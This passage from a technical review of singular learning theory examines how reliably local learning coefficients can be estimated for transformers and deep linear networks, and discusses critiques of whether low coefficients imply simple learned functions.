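After testing plain SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested these two samplers, the ones they most wanted to compare, on a language model. The model had four layers of eight attention heads each, and they trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text. They estimated the LLC of individual heads at several checkpoints with four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³, and show the results for one head in the third layer.

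RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its recorded losses had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned undefined numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible ones with no clear sign of trouble. Hitchcock and Hoogland call such estimates inaccurate, but without a true value the experiment shows only that they differ from estimates at other step sizes.

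This check can detect numerical instability and sensitivity to settings, but not an error that all the settings share. In their own benchmark, for example, RMSPropSGLD consistently overestimated the LLC of small deep linear networks at generic parameters, with a low spread. On a transformer, with no exact value to compare against, the same behaviour would look like success.

Simple counting can add an upper limit. The model has 256 hidden dimensions and each head uses 32, so the four weight matrices of one head contain 32,768 numbers, apart from biases. Changing the basis of the 32 dimensions in which the head compares positions leaves its output unchanged, and so does changing the basis of the 32 dimensions through which it passes information. Each change has 32² = 1,024 free directions. At an exact minimum where these matrices have full rank, the head's LLC is therefore at most

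(32,768 − 2,048)/2 = 15,360.

A higher estimate must be wrong, although a lower one could also be badly wrong.

### Rescaling the weights

The same symmetries allow a sharper test. Smooth invertible changes of parameters leave the LLC unchanged, so estimates before and after such a change should agree. For example, one can multiply an attention head's query matrix by 10 and divide its key matrix by 10. The head compares positions by multiplying queries and keys, so the two changes cancel.

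A model with two weights, a and b, and K = h(ab − 1)²/2 shows what this test can detect. Its LLC is 1/2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the curvature across the curve is 2h at a = b = 1 and about 100h at a = 10, b = 1/10. A step size that works at the first point can make the chain diverge at the second. The localising prior can also make the estimates differ, because it depends on distance in the original weights. Disagreement between the estimates at the two points would therefore show that the estimate depends on which of the equivalent sets of weights represents the network.

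Passing a rescaling test would be much less informative than failing one, because an estimator that always returned half the number of parameters, or half the correct value, would also pass. The published test on ReLU networks was weaker still, because Furman and Lau adjusted the sampler by hand to match the rescaling. Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test for attention heads with an adaptive sampler.

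### Freezing all but two weights

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues propose a way to get exact values inside a large network. Freezing all but two weights makes the loss a function of two variables, and their algorithm can find the learning coefficient whenever that function is equivalent to a polynomial. This extends the frozen-weight estimates for attention heads, for which no exact values are known. To support studying such small slices, they cite work in which a two-dimensional plane contained 40% to 90% of the variation in training paths.

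That plane combines many weights, whereas a slice made of two individual weights may miss almost all of the variation. Finding the polynomial is also difficult, because a transformer's outputs, which involve exponentials and divisions, are not polynomials in its weights. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that general networks may need new techniques, which they do not provide. They have not yet carried out the proposal on a transformer.

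If it worked, this two-weight comparison would show whether a sampler handles the flat directions of a real transformer's loss, and the text would no longer have to come from an artificial source. But it would leave out the thousands of directions of very different steepness that make large networks hard to sample. The coefficient of a two-weight slice is never above 1. It would often equal 1 because the loss is quadratic in both weights, in which case the slice would test very little.

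The coefficients of slices also do not add up to the coefficient of the network. Suppose a thousand weights affect the loss only through their sum, so that K = (w₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀)². The full coefficient is 1/2. If we divide the weights into 500 pairs, each pair also has a coefficient of 1/2, so the pairs' coefficients add up to 250.

An algorithm that computes exact coefficients can also disagree with a sampler when both work correctly. The loss x² + 10⁻⁶y² + y⁴ has an exact coefficient of 1, because the tiny quadratic term dominates y⁴ once |y| is below 0.001. But at that scale the loss is only about 10⁻¹², so with any practical amount of data a sampler would behave as if the loss were x² + y⁴ and return about 3/4. Trained weights are rarely exactly zero or exactly equal, so near-degeneracies like this one may be more common in transformers than exact ones.

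*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the general objection that the formula of singular learning theory (SLT) assumes an exact singularity, and that with finite data its errors could be very large in high-dimensional networks, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. In *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, Vaintrob accepts that experiments with these samplers find interesting quantities, but objects to the assumption that an expansion around a singularity explains them. On this view, a transformer estimate may be a useful measurement at a particular temperature even if it is a poor estimate of λ.

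### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Even if someone solved all these problems and could measure a transformer's LLC exactly, it would still be unclear what a low value implies about the function the network has learned. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well from limited data. The posterior favours parameters with low coefficients, but these parameters need not compute simple functions. Whether they do depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, which the general theorems barely restrict.

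His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The constant function 1 is the simplest fit to the single data point (1, 1). Skalse argues that the model tends to learn complicated fits instead, such as x⁴, because more directions in parameter space leave them unchanged.

The exact coefficients do not support this example. If the inputs cover an interval, matching the constant function 1 requires five separate coefficients to be correct, and each condition contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2. The same count gives 5/2 for x⁴. The multiplicities are 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so the free energy slightly favours the simpler function. With only the data point (1, 1), the LLC is 1/2 at every exact fit. This calculation is not from a published source. Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the LLC estimator,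 wrote in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that he was not sure which of the functions had the lower coefficient.

In their reply to Skalse, Lau and colleagues use the model w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂ to distinguish the complexity of a model from the complexity of the task. Even a perfect estimator would rank the lookup table f₂ as simpler than the simple function f₁, because it would return 1/16 for f₂ and 1/2 for f₁.

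Murfet makes the same distinction with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. He also separates the question of how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to answering the first question and agrees that it is far from answering the second. But he thinks it reduces the second to the more specific question of why neural networks have low coefficients on such data.

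*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that the coefficient does depend on the map from parameters to distributions and determines the average error of Bayesian prediction. This is correct, but it does not answer Skalse's question, because someone still has to show that the map in real networks gives simple functions low coefficients. Skalse thinks it almost certainly does. He and Murfet eventually agree on most technical points, including that the theory may help explain sudden changes during training.

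Safety also depends on whether the learned function is the intended one. Levine notes that the theory does not rule out a low-coefficient shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training data but fails elsewhere. In the bracket task, counting brackets is such a shortcut if the goal is to recognise correct nesting.

### Bayesian theory and gradient descent

The Bayesian posterior provably favors low learning coefficients, but developers train transformers by gradient descent. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent finds. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between the posterior and gradient descent as a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. They count their own results as further evidence because interventions derived from the posterior had the predicted effects on networks trained in the usual way.

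Skalse does not consider the gap a serious problem because he finds the two processes similar in practice. Another commenter on his post thinks people underrate the difference, and points out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the answers even though a solution that generalises is available.

Deep linear networks show how the two can agree in one respect and differ in another. Levine reviews the case of two weight matrices that start small and balanced. If the target has singular value s in some direction, the network's coefficient a in that direction follows

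τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Solving this equation shows that a reaches half its final value at time (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1), where a₀ is its starting value. Directions with large s therefore come first if all the starting values are equal.

A Bayesian learner also learns directions with large singular values first, but for a different reason. With noise of variance one, leaving out a direction with singular value s worsens the fit by about ns²/2 but avoids a complexity penalty proportional to log n. The learner includes the direction once the loss of fit exceeds the penalty. If s is halved, the learner therefore needs roughly four times as much data, whereas gradient descent needs only about twice as much time. Unlike the posterior, gradient descent also depends on starting values, so it can learn a direction with smaller s first if that direction has a larger starting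 value.

Levine proposes establishing the missing link in this system first, because both sides can be calculated there. This requires defining a suitable coefficient at the saddle points where gradient descent pauses, then proving or refuting that it rises each time the loss falls. Researchers often describe transformer training in these terms, but the question is open even for a product of two matrices.
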